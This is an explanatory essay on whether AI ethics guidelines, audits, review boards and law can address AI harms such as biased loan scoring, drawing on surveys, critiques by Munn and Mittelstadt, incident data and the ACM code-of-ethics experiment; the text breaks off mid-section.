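# Can AI's ethical problems be solved through guidance and institutional practice?

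## What AI ethics guidelines are and how they are meant to work

An AI ethics guideline is a document of principles or requirements meant to steer how people build or use artificial intelligence, without legal force of its own. Companies, ministries, professional societies and campaign groups have published hundreds of them, most since 2016. They address much the same problems: discrimination, decisions that nobody can explain, careless handling of personal data, surveillance, and unsafe products. Critics complain that the guidelines are vague and unenforced, and some conclude that guidance cannot address the underlying problems. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what one can reasonably expect a guideline to do, and on what other arrangements it needs to support it.

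A bank loan can raise several of these problems at once. Suppose a bank scores applicants with a model trained on its past lending, and the model turns down a woman with a steady income. She may not know that software scored her, and the loan officer may be unable to tell her which facts counted against her. The score may rest on data she gave to another company for another purpose. If the bank used to lend mostly to men, the model may have learned to reject women more often than men who are no likelier to repay, even if nobody at the bank intended it.

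A few well-publicised cases drew public attention to such problems. In 2016 journalists reported on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be labelled higher-risk and then not reoffend. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the public learned from the Cambridge Analytica affair that political advertisers had profiled people using personal data taken without consent. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Worldwide AI ethics* that events like these helped set off what they call the "AI ethics boom". Of the 200 documents they gathered from 37 countries, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, and 61 from 2018 alone.

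### Who wrote the guidelines and what they contain

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), an earlier, smaller and much-cited survey, found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Universities, international bodies, non-profits and professional associations had issued most of the rest. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. In 24 cases the issuer was addressing its own members or employees, which matters because a company that writes rules for itself also decides whether anyone checks them.

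No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What it would mean for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | The bank tells her that a model scored her, and on what grounds |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Being a woman does not lower her chances |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | The bank tests and secures the model before anyone's credit depends on it |
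| Responsibility | 60 | An identifiable person or office answers for a wrong refusal |
| Privacy | 47 | The bank uses only data that she agreed to share for this purpose |

The guidelines agree less than the counts of shared principles suggest. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents calling for transparency recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing data use, a system's limitations, or investments in AI. Corrêa and colleagues cite a sharper difference over privacy, taken from another survey. A 2018 Chinese white paper acknowledged that AI might collect more information from the population than people had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for making the public aware enough of data collection to consent to it effectively.

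Only 2 per cent of the documents in the larger survey offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or a program for removing bias from a model. The same survey found that 98 per cent were legally non-binding, but this is not very informative, because a search for guidelines will mostly find non-binding documents. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, describes a more informative count from Arizona State University, which found 634 "soft law" programmes for AI between 2001 and 2019. "Soft law" here means any programme that creates substantial expectations which a government cannot directly enforce, including private standards and best practices as well as guidelines. About 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned some mechanism for implementation or enforcement.

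Enforcement means detecting breaches and imposing consequences for them. It is part of institutional practice, meaning here the standing arrangements that put guidance into effect, such as review boards, audits, staff roles, reporting duties and sanctions. An organisation with a guideline but no institutional practice may be sincere, but it can also easily practise ethics washing, which means publicising ethical commitments to improve its reputation or head off regulation without changing its conduct. Jobin and colleagues noted in 2019 that critics already suspected the private sector of this. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the industry was quick to propose its own rules once the public began to demand regulation, though they accept that many of the promises may be genuine. Readers cannot tell which ones are from the documents alone, because a cynical guideline can have the same wording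 as a sincere one.

### From a principle to a requirement

The principle "AI should be fair" is too general for an engineer to act on. To operationalise a principle is to turn it into a requirement, so that someone, ideally a non-ethicist, can check whether it has been met. SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, tried to do this for "smart information systems" (SIS), its term for artificial intelligence and big data. For the principle that AI should be unbiased, SHERPA's *Guidelines for Ethical Development and Use of SIS* requires an organisation that deploys a system to ensure, among other things, that "a process allows others to flag issues related to harmful bias".

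*D3.2 Guidelines for the development and the use of SIS* (Lundgren, Brey and colleagues, 2019) places more than 70 requirements under seven broad principles. The philosopher Björn Lundgren has since quoted several of these requirements to defend guidelines against Luke Munn, who holds that they are useless. One of those he quotes, on bias while a system is in use, requires the organisation to have a strategy or a set of procedures for avoiding unfair bias related to the input data, based on an assessment of the limitations that come from the composition of its data sets.

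For the bank, this is a real advance on the principle. An inspector can ask to see the procedure and the assessment of the lending data. If the bank has neither, it has failed, and the inspector doesn't need a theory of justice to show it. But the inspector can check only the process, and a bank could have both documents on file and still refuse women who would have repaid. To catch that, somebody has to measure results, for instance by comparing approval rates and error rates across groups of customers before the model goes live. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, uses this example to illustrate fairness in credit scoring. Measuring results is also difficult because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

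Some SHERPA requirements are also harder to check than others. Another that Lundgren quotes is that developers should balance a system's explainability against its performance "appropriately" for the context, with the advice that accuracy may matter more in health care and explainability more in policing. This is sensible guidance, but two honest inspectors could easily disagree about whether a given hospital had followed it. An organisation can narrow the disagreement by recording which balance it chose and why, so that inspectors at least have a decision to examine.

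### What review, audit and law add

A checkable requirement is of little use until someone checks it. *Ethics Without Teeth* (2026), a review of 54 national and international declarations on AI, gives the example of fairness, which could appear in every country's declaration and still have no enforcement mechanism anywhere. It therefore sorts AI ethics into declarative, procedural and institutionalised tiers. An organisation can move beyond declaration through internal review, external audit and law, each of which provides something the others lack.

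Internal review lets people question a particular AI system while they can still change it. At the bank, a committee might look at the loan model before launch and hold it back if women with good records fare worse. The committee must have the authority to do this. Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026), in *Sceptical by design*, point out that an organisation can publish its principles and assign all the proper roles while nobody with authority ever questions a specific deployment. As a simple test, they suggest that managers try to name one occasion in the past year when internal doubt changed a decision about an AI system. Internal reviewers have the best access to the facts, but they also work for the organisation whose product they may have to delay.

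An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and insiders or outsiders may carry it out. Outsiders add independence and sometimes examine parts that insiders never thought to check. Blasco-Arcas and Lee cite the example of Facebook's job advertisements. Its parent company, Meta, had restricted how advertisers could target people, but in October 2025 the Défenseur des Droits, the French rights ombudsman, ruled that the algorithm that delivers the advertisements discriminated by gender: it had shown mechanics' jobs almost exclusively to men and preschool teaching jobs almost exclusively to women. Meta's controls applied to the advertisers' choices, but the discrimination arose afterwards, in delivery. The ruling was not strictly an audit, but it shows the same advantage of looking from outside.

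The early guidelines made little provision for such checks. Jobin and colleagues found that proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions. Only four of the guidelines compared in Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) mention certification for AI products. Auditors also depend on the earlier step because they need criteria, and a principle such as "be fair" is too vague to serve as one. Technical standards now supply some criteria. For example, the engineers' association IEEE developed several standards from a discussion document on ethical design.

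A bank can ignore an ethics guideline or decline to commission an audit, but a statute binds it whether or not it agrees, and a regulator or court can impose a penalty if it doesn't comply. Laws that weren't written specifically for AI can also hold companies responsible for their AI systems. In a 2024 case, an Air Canada customer relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada's defence was that the chatbot, not the airline, had to answer for what it told customers. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable, without requiring the customer to show that the airline had broken any principle of AI ethics.

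Guidance on AI came before binding rules, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) recounts. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* cites as leading examples UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics of November 2021 and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which were adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. When a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations what influenced their decisions about responsible AI in 2025, 60 per cent named the EU's general data protection law and 43 per cent its AI Act. Only 16 per cent named the OECD principles, down from 21 per cent a year before. But 36 per cent named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 33 per cent named the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, although both are voluntary. Legal force therefore does not explain the whole difference,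 and companies also seem to make more use of guidance that is detailed enough to follow.

AI regulation does not always become stricter. Stanford HAI reports that US federal policy has moved towards deregulation, while state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills.

### How many organisations have policies, and how many monitor their systems

Companies now commonly report having responsible AI policies. In the survey with McKinsey, whose sample excluded China, the share of organisations without one fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2025. The average maturity score was 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices and 4 means that they are fully in operation.

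What companies publish looks much thinner. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. Of these, 43.7 per cent communicated an AI strategy and 40 per cent reported oversight by a board or committee, but only 13 per cent aligned their strategy with a formal governance framework and 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Companies may do things they do not disclose, so these figures are best read as lower bounds.

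Figures on whether organisations monitor their running AI systems for errors and misuse come closest to showing daily practice. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) found that 75 per cent of organisations had a policy on the use of AI, 54 per cent had a plan for responding to incidents, and 48 per cent monitored their live systems. The gap suggests that practice lags behind policy, but the evidence is weak. The survey's 351 respondents came largely through newsletters and online advertising, and a company in the AI governance business sponsored it. Only 30 per cent of the organisations had put a generative AI system into production, so some of those that did no monitoring may have had little to monitor. A larger poll of more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security and related fields, ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), also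 found signs of limited human oversight of AI decisions. Pressure to get products to market quickly may be one reason, since 45 per cent of Gradient Flow's respondents named it as an obstacle to governance, more than named any other.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Blasco-Arcas and Lee take this rise, despite the spread of policies, as a sign that governance is failing. The rise isn't enough to show that, because the count also grows with the use of AI and with press attention, and nobody knows what it would have been without the policies.

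In the Stanford HAI survey, the share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29 to 22 per cent between 2024 and 2025, even as policies spread. The share working on explainability fell from 26 to 23 per cent. Over the same year, the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, and the share working on cybersecurity rose from 53 to 61 per cent. A change in who answered may account for some of this, but the work that declined concerns fairness and transparency, the two principles that guidelines contain most often. The risks that gained attention cost companies money directly, whereas an unfair loan refusal mainly harms the applicant.

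## The argument from weak guidelines to unsolvable problems

If an organisation ignores its own AI guideline, the cause may be poor enforcement, or guidance may be the wrong tool. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, the media scholar Luke Munn (2022) takes the second, harsher view. He argues that ethical principles have failed to reduce the racial, social and environmental damage that AI does, because they are meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn does not claim that the problems themselves have no remedy, though readers could easily draw that conclusion. Reaching it from his criticisms requires several further steps, most of them doubtful.

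### Munn's charges

Munn uses "meaningless" to mean that the key terms are so open to interpretation that people with incompatible aims can all endorse them. One of his examples is the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 guideline from the Université de Montréal, which includes the principle that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Computing helps people communicate and trade, but it also adds to carbon emissions, so it can benefit humans while harming other creatures. "Sustainability", which a European advisory group included in its statement on AI, is just as open to interpretation. Free-market enthusiasts can argue that deregulation sustains life by making people richer, and the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. Even privacy scholars disagree about what privacy is. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had warned that companies might go "ethics shopping"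 among the many guidelines for norms that suit them. Munn thinks companies don't need to shop around, since they can take any guideline and define "justice" to fit a product they have already designed.

Munn's charge of isolation concerns the engineers' surroundings. He cites a survey of more than 200 women with long careers in Silicon Valley, 60 per cent of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and a study of 12 Australian university curricula that covered professionalism but neglected larger aims such as the betterment of society. He concludes that developers work in an "a-ethical" space, where ethical questions never come up, rather than one where they defy ethical norms. The evidence is uneven. Harassment shows that a workplace treats women badly, but it is weak evidence of how the software made there will treat loan applicants. Interviews at five companies developing AI are more relevant,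 though the sample is small. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics mattered, but nobody said that their development practice took it into account.

A guideline is toothless if breaking it has no consequences. Munn mentions Google's external AI council, which had no power to veto a project. Hagendorff had already reached a similar conclusion in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, where he borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's image of ethics as a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane. He adds that a company with its own published rules can suggest to legislators that no specific law is necessary. If legislators believe this, a toothless guideline does more harm than having no guideline.

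Munn also argues that in a "zero-sum world", the money and expertise that go into writing principles are lost to more effective work. But he gives no figures for what guidelines cost, and no evidence that the same money would otherwise have paid for audits. Guidelines can also contribute to the work he prefers, as when the IEEE based technical standards on a discussion document. Hagendorff's worry that guidelines delay legislation is more plausible, because even a guideline that cost almost nothing to write can delay legal protection by years, though nobody can show how much sooner the laws would have come without it.

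### Why principles do more work in medicine

Medical ethics relies on four very broad principles, which many AI guidelines closely resemble, and their vagueness does not seem to have ruined it. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, attributes the difference between the two fields to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: a common aim with duties to the patient, a long professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

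A doctor is officially supposed to put the patient's interests first, whereas the developer of a loan model works for an employer and perhaps a client bank, not for the applicant. Doctors also inherit a detailed account of what a good doctor does, which the profession has revised after its failures. In daily work they follow hospital policies and precedents, which ethics committees and professional boards have worked out from difficult cases, and they rarely reason from high-level principles. A doctor who behaves badly enough can lose the licence to practise, but an engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working, because the job requires no licence.

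Mittelstadt thinks AI would be harder to professionalise even if people tried. Large teams from several disciplines build AI systems, and often nobody understands a whole system. The developers may also never learn whom their decisions hurt, whereas a surgeon usually does.

These are good reasons to doubt that adopting principles like medicine's will make AI companies behave like hospitals, but weaker reasons to think that nothing could make them behave better. People built medicine's boards and licensing schemes, and Mittelstadt wants some equivalents for AI, including independent ethical audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems. He says that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties to users and the people whose data a system processes. In 2019 he thought stronger accountability was unlikely in the near term. The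 EU has since adopted its AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents, though it does not license developers.

### The pessimist's argument in five steps

To get from these criticisms to the conclusion that AI's ethical problems are unsolvable, a pessimist has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Existing AI ethics guidelines are vague, isolated and unenforced.
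2. Any guideline would have these faults.
3. Audits, review boards and rules inherit the faults.
4. So guidance and institutional practice cannot solve AI's ethical problems.
5. So nothing can.

Munn, Mittelstadt and Hagendorff all accept something like step 1, but none defends the whole argument. Step 1 is largely right about guidelines as a group. Lundgren accuses Munn of cherry-picking, and SHERPA's 70-odd requirements do show that some guidelines are much better than Munn's examples. But Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools in so few documents that bad guidelines are easy to find without cherry-picking.

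It is harder to say how little the guidelines have achieved. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that framework documents have changed the ethical design of AI systems, but it takes this judgement from Mittelstadt's 2019 article and adds no new measurement. It also cites surveys in which AI developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to put performance and innovation first. This fits the charge of isolation better than it fits Munn's picture of developers to whom ethical questions never occur.

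### Must every guideline be vague and toothless?

To support step 2, the pessimist can quote Munn's remark that operationalising AI ethics promises to be "difficult or even impossible". Lundgren replies that Munn expects too much of a guideline, which needs checkable requirements but no technical design. Where people disagree about privacy, a guideline can adopt an existing legal framework, apply the strictest available conception, or require the organisation to choose a policy, disclose it and enforce it. The same applies to fairness, where some reasonable measures are mathematically incompatible, so a guideline that imposed one measure everywhere would sometimes impose the wrong one. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) similarly replies to Munn that principles should not have to do everything that rules do, because a community has to distil them into standards and rules first.

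Munn has come close to this view himself. In an interview published in Hendrix's *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (2022), he declined to call the professional code of the ACM, a computing association, "fruitless" and described it as a good starting point. He suggested that for a particular group of engineers, "transparency" might mean showing users how a system makes its decisions. That suggestion is already a step towards operationalising the principle.

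People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on what their principles mean. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members usually agreed when they discussed specific cases, and began to diverge when they turned to the principles behind their answers. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who took part, had expected the members to fight over their moral and religious differences. This counts against the idea that contested terms make practical agreement impossible. It is less helpful to people who write guidelines, since the members reached agreement by discussing cases, and a list of principles might have got in the way.

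Lundgren's proposal to require companies to make choices and disclose them works less well for people who cannot choose which systems are used on them. He says that users can decide whether they want a product once the company has disclosed its choice, though he admits this works less well where the available products are much alike. But a loan applicant did not choose the bank's model, and a person flagged by police software cannot switch to another product. Such people can learn from the disclosure what to complain about, but they still need somewhere to take the complaint.

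His answer to the charge of isolation is less convincing. He says guidelines can address a bad workplace by requiring a better one, and he quotes a SHERPA requirement that organisations establish a culture with "a low tolerance threshold for unethical behaviors". This is a poor requirement by his own test, because a non-specialist could not easily tell whether a company had met it. A company with the culture Munn describes could also adopt the requirement without noticing any conflict.

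Lundgren largely concedes that a guideline has no force on its own, but he argues that this shows only that someone has to add enforcement. The law could leave room for guidelines to fill in details, or a company could declare in a legally binding way that it follows a guideline and become liable if it doesn't. He also points to the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that its product meets important EU standards. Manufacturers generally award themselves the mark, and Lundgren accepts that such a scheme depends partly on good actors. It also depends on product law, under which authorities can order a falsely marked product off the market. A similar scheme for AI would therefore be only as reliable as the authority that checks it, and without such an authority it would add little to a company's promise.

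Lundgren's most general reply is that AI guidelines are in their "methodological adolescence", so we should not expect every solution yet. This would be more persuasive if he said when the field should have matured, because without a date a defender can explain away any failure as immaturity. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) divides the field's history into periods of principles, practical tools and, still to come, tools adapted to their context. It finds little evidence that the earlier tools affected the governance of AI. The next tools may do better, but that has yet to be shown.

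The history of medicine is not reassuring either. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847. The Nuremberg Code on human experiments followed a century later, after Nazi atrocities, and the Belmont Report came in 1978, after the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt observes that egregious failures often prompted the changes. If AI ethics matures in the same way, it may take a long time, and many people may get hurt first. Defenders of the field would need evidence that it is maturing, such as a growing share of companies that work on fairness, but that share fell between 2024 and 2025 in the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey.

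Step 2 is still false as stated, since some guidelines already contain requirements that an inspector can check. But no guideline enforces itself, as Lundgren accepts. The pessimist therefore has to show that the institutions that might enforce guidelines are no better.

### Do audits and boards inherit the faults?

Step 3 has some merit. Vague guidelines leave auditors without criteria. A company that appoints its own ethics board can also choose agreeable members, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client.

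*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment in India that tested this last problem directly. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the government standard for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 per cent did. The researchers then changed the auditors' incentives for some of the plants. The auditors reported more truthfully, and these plants reduced their emissions.

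The experiment supports the pessimist's suspicion of audits but undermines the pessimist's conclusion. The arrangement around the audits did introduce a fault, which the researchers reduced by changing the arrangement. Applying this result to AI requires care, because the Indian auditors were measuring a pollutant against a number the government had set, while an auditor of the bank's loan model may first have to choose a measure of fairness. That is a reason to settle the criterion before the audit, but it does not show that auditing is futile.

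Research on codes of conduct also suggests that a written code has little effect on its own. In an experiment that Munn cites, software developers who had read the ACM's code made much the same decisions as those who had not. Mittelstadt reports a meta-analysis, mostly of evidence from outside computing, in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations embedded it in their culture and actively enforced it. *Good apples in good barrels*, a study of how conscientious people respond to enforcement, warns that this conclusion rests on a limited number of studies. If it holds, the weakness of written codes does not show that enforcement is also weak.

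Munn does not accept step 3 either. He recommends audits and clear lines of accountability, backed by lawsuits, fines and bans. In the interview, he asked policymakers to turn principles into enforceable law, and gave the example of a Chinese rule against using algorithms to charge people different prices. Hagendorff also wants binding law, independent audits, and complaints bodies that would compensate people for harm.

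Munn's alternative, auditing, still needs better guidelines, alongside the institutions to enforce them. One audit framework he recommends would have developers check at each stage how well their work matches the organisation's principles, which they cannot do if the organisation has none or if its principles are meaningless. Even audits of narrow, measurable things like accuracy rely on ethics, though a pessimist might deny it. A check for accuracy across sex and skin type, which Munn also praises, assumes that a system should work equally well for everyone.

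Many organisations have never seriously tried these institutions. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, notes that organisations adopt internal audits less often because they are among the harder ethical practices to implement. It describes ethics washing as a gap between policy and regular practice, so an audit or a board isn't a sham merely because companies sometimes use one for show. Low adoption is a serious practical problem, and it may be hard to change while speed is more profitable than caution, but it cannot show that audits fail when organisations carry them out.

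### Three meanings of "solved"

Whether guidance and institutions can solve the problems (step 4) depends on what "solved" means. It can mean that the harm is eliminated, that it is reduced to an acceptable level, or that people have settled a conflict of values by a legitimate procedure, even if some still dislike the result.

Eliminating the harm would require that no woman ever again lose a loan from the bank because of her sex. No institution is likely to achieve this, so in this sense step 4 is probably true, but it is not very interesting because medicine would fail the same test. Mittelstadt acknowledges that centuries of professional standards have not entirely prevented negligence, and few people conclude from this that medical ethics is useless.

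Reducing the harm to an acceptable level is a more reasonable demand, and Munn's own complaint is that principles fail to mitigate damage "in any meaningful sense". The bank might meet this demand by lowering the rate of wrongful refusals among women to the rate among men, and by keeping both low. Whether institutions can do this is an empirical question, and the vagueness of the word "fairness" doesn't settle it. Somebody also has to decide what level is acceptable, and the bank has an obvious interest in that decision.

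That decision may call for a legitimate procedure. Munn asks what is fair "and who gets to decide it", and a better definition of fairness will not settle who decides. For the bank, a legitimate procedure might give applicants a say in the choice of fairness measure, published reasons for it and a right of appeal. Mittelstadt thinks that serious disagreements over principle are to be expected and do not need to be "solved", which is right if solving them means getting everyone to agree. A society can still settle what a bank may do while the disagreement continues. But a legitimate procedure doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The bank could consult everyone properly and keep refusing creditworthy women.

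The last step, from "guidance and institutions cannot solve the problems" to "nothing can", does not follow on any of these meanings. Even if no audit or rule could make the loan model fair, the bank could stop using it, or a legislature could ban such models. Munn himself lists halting an AI service altogether among the possible remedies. A ban also needs enforcement, but of a simpler kind, because an inspector only has to find out whether the bank is using the model, not whether it is fair.

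Giving up a system has drawbacks. Some applicants whom the model would have approved may be refused loans, and the bank goes back to relying on the loan officers whose past decisions taught the model to discriminate. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can obscure people's responsibility for the values and behaviour that the systems embody. If the bank abandons the model and changes nothing else, the discrimination may continue even though AI is no longer involved.

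Whether to repair a system or abandon it is itself an ethical question, which is one reason not to discard ethics along with bad guidelines. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) calls this mistake "ethics bashing" and argues that critics make it when they treat moral philosophy as a cover for bad conduct, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk. She sees ethics as a way of inquiring into which policies are better, without favouring any particular board or code. Munn's title makes it easy to confuse ethics with guidelines, but in the article he says that he means ethics in the narrow sense of a set of moral principles.

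Van Maanen is not fully persuaded by this defence. He suggests that if companies can misuse ethics so easily, this may be a real limitation of ethics itself, and he blames the habit of reasoning from principles and theories. His objection is strong against lists of principles but weaker against the inquiry Bietti describes. His own alternative, a close study of cases and their politics, looks much like a version of that inquiry.

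### What evidence would decide the question

The pessimist's remaining claim is that, in practice, guidance and institutions do not reduce harm to an acceptable level. Evidence can support or weaken this claim at five levels: adoption of a measure, changed conduct, a changed system, reduced harm, and persistence over time.

| Level | Finding that would support the pessimist | Finding that would count against the pessimist |
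|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Organisations refuse to set up audits or sanctions even under pressure | They set them up, though this alone proves little |
| Changed conduct | Staff under an enforced rule decide as they did before | Staff delay, alter or drop a system because of the rule |
| Changed system | Staff raise concerns and the company releases the system unaltered | The system behaves differently when someone measures it |
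| Reduced harm | The system does better in tests but the people affected fare no better | Fewer people suffer the harm than without the measure |
| Persistence | The gains fade once attention or funding moves on | The gains outlast new managers and new versions of the product |

Adoption is the weakest evidence against the pessimist, because Munn starts from the fact that organisations have adopted so many guidelines. The failure of an unenforced guideline supports only step 1. To support step 4, the pessimist needs cases in which an organisation applied a measure seriously and the harm continued. Step 4 is the claim that guidance and institutions *cannot* solve the problems, so one well-documented success at the levels of harm and persistence would refute it as a general claim. It would not show that success is common or that other companies will copy it.

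The levels also help to locate a failure. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) finds that an ethical concern can get lost at several points in AI development. People may not notice it, or may notice it but give something else more weight. Others may block or displace it. Even after developers have built the concern into a system, the organisation may narrow it, fail to sustain it or never deploy the system. These failures need different remedies. Training might help a developer who has not noticed that the loan model disadvantages women, but it won't help one whose manager has overruled their objection.

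### What incident reports can tell

For *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then used automated keyword searches and the database's own labels to look for signs of the practices called for by the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework.

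In 77.1 per cent of the incidents they found no evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts brought 456 of the failures to light, while the organisations' own monitoring caught only 24. In 57.5 per cent of cases they found signs that somebody had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred. If the keyword searches are roughly right, withdrawing a system is a common remedy, which counts against the claim that nothing can be done.

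The 77.1 per cent figure does not mean that over three-quarters of the organisations broke the law. The EU adopted the Act only in June 2024, after many of the incidents had happened, and it had not fully taken effect when Mumtaz and colleagues wrote. Press reports may also omit monitoring that took place. The records contained so little information about data protection that the researchers could classify only 7.8 per cent of the 219 relevant incidents.

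The most striking result from Mumtaz and colleagues is that 87.5 per cent of internally detected incidents at least partly met the Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders detected. They warn that the internal group is small and that the organisations in it may be better run in other ways. A more basic difficulty is that they judged whether an organisation monitored its system partly by how the incident had come to light. An organisation that caught its own failure was therefore likely to count as monitoring almost by definition, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether monitoring improves anything else.

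The database also contains only failures that became public. If a bank catches a biased model before launch through monitoring, or quietly repairs it afterwards, there may be nothing to report. The database will tend to miss the successes of institutional practice, and it may exaggerate the share of failures that outsiders find. It can show that many known failures have no visible trace of monitoring. That fits the pessimist's view that companies are negligent, but it also fits the view that monitoring would work if more companies tried it. To tell these apart for the loan model, somebody would have to count how many creditworthy women the bank refuses per thousand applications, before and after it starts monitoring, and compare the change with that at a similar bank without monitoring.

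## Experiments on whether written codes change decisions

Counting wrongful refusals at two banks would take years and need the banks' consent. Testing whether a written code changes people's decisions is easier, because a researcher can show the code to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves' choices. One such test from computing, which Munn and other critics of guidelines often cite, supports a narrower conclusion than they usually draw from it.

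### The ACM code experiment

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) studied 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the ACM's code of ethics was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the rest only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

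Everyone then read 11 vignettes, short stories ending in a choice between two actions, and said what they would do or that they were unsure. The researchers adapted seven from programmers' online forum questions about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, and took the other four from an older study of business students. They favoured dilemmas that had divided a pilot group because they reasoned that people don't need a code to answer easy questions. They also kept two that resembled recent scandals. In one, a developer could take company data home, as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had done before leaving for a competitor. The other resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

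The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. The result held when the researchers left out two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent time on the page about the company. The professionals had all just heard that their employer cared about ethics. Yet in the vignette modelled on Dieselgate, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 who had seen the code would write the cheating software, as would 21 of the 56 who had not.

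Because that introduction gave the control group a brief appeal to ethics too, the experiment tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to such an appeal. This is a harder test than comparing a code with no appeal at all. The code also had little room to improve answers to some questions. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken the company's data home, and that student had not seen the code.

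The experiment was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably. With groups of 49 and 56, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference on an evenly divided question only if the difference is at least about 27 percentage points, and correcting for the 11 questions asked would raise that threshold. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the same answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not see it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chance can easily produce one such gap among so many comparisons, so it isn't evidence that the code worked. But because the experiment was too small to distinguish a 21-point effect from chance, its results don't rule out a smaller effect that would still be worthwhile.

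Most importantly, the participants read the code only once and then answered hypothetical questions. Nobody trained them, no manager or colleague mentioned the code again, and they faced no penalty for breaking it. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than behaviour, partly because the software engineering researchers they had interviewed in a pilot seemed reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas. A meta-analysis of unethical choices at work by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño found that several factors predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions, so a null result for intentions may not hold for behaviour.

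Some later writers have ignored these limits. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) cites the experiment as showing that developers "had not changed their ways of working at all", though the researchers never observed anyone working. Murphy-Hill said more carefully in NC State's announcement (2018) that the team had been "unable to find any effect" of the code on decisions.

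The one difference the experiment found was unrelated to the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, compared with about a quarter of the other students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that it may help to show developers how their decisions resemble notorious ones. This is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway.

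### What helped engineers build a less biased algorithm

A stronger test would look at what engineers build. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application. About 80 per cent of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and most of the others were freelancers. Each algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also ran the algorithms on pairs of candidates identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

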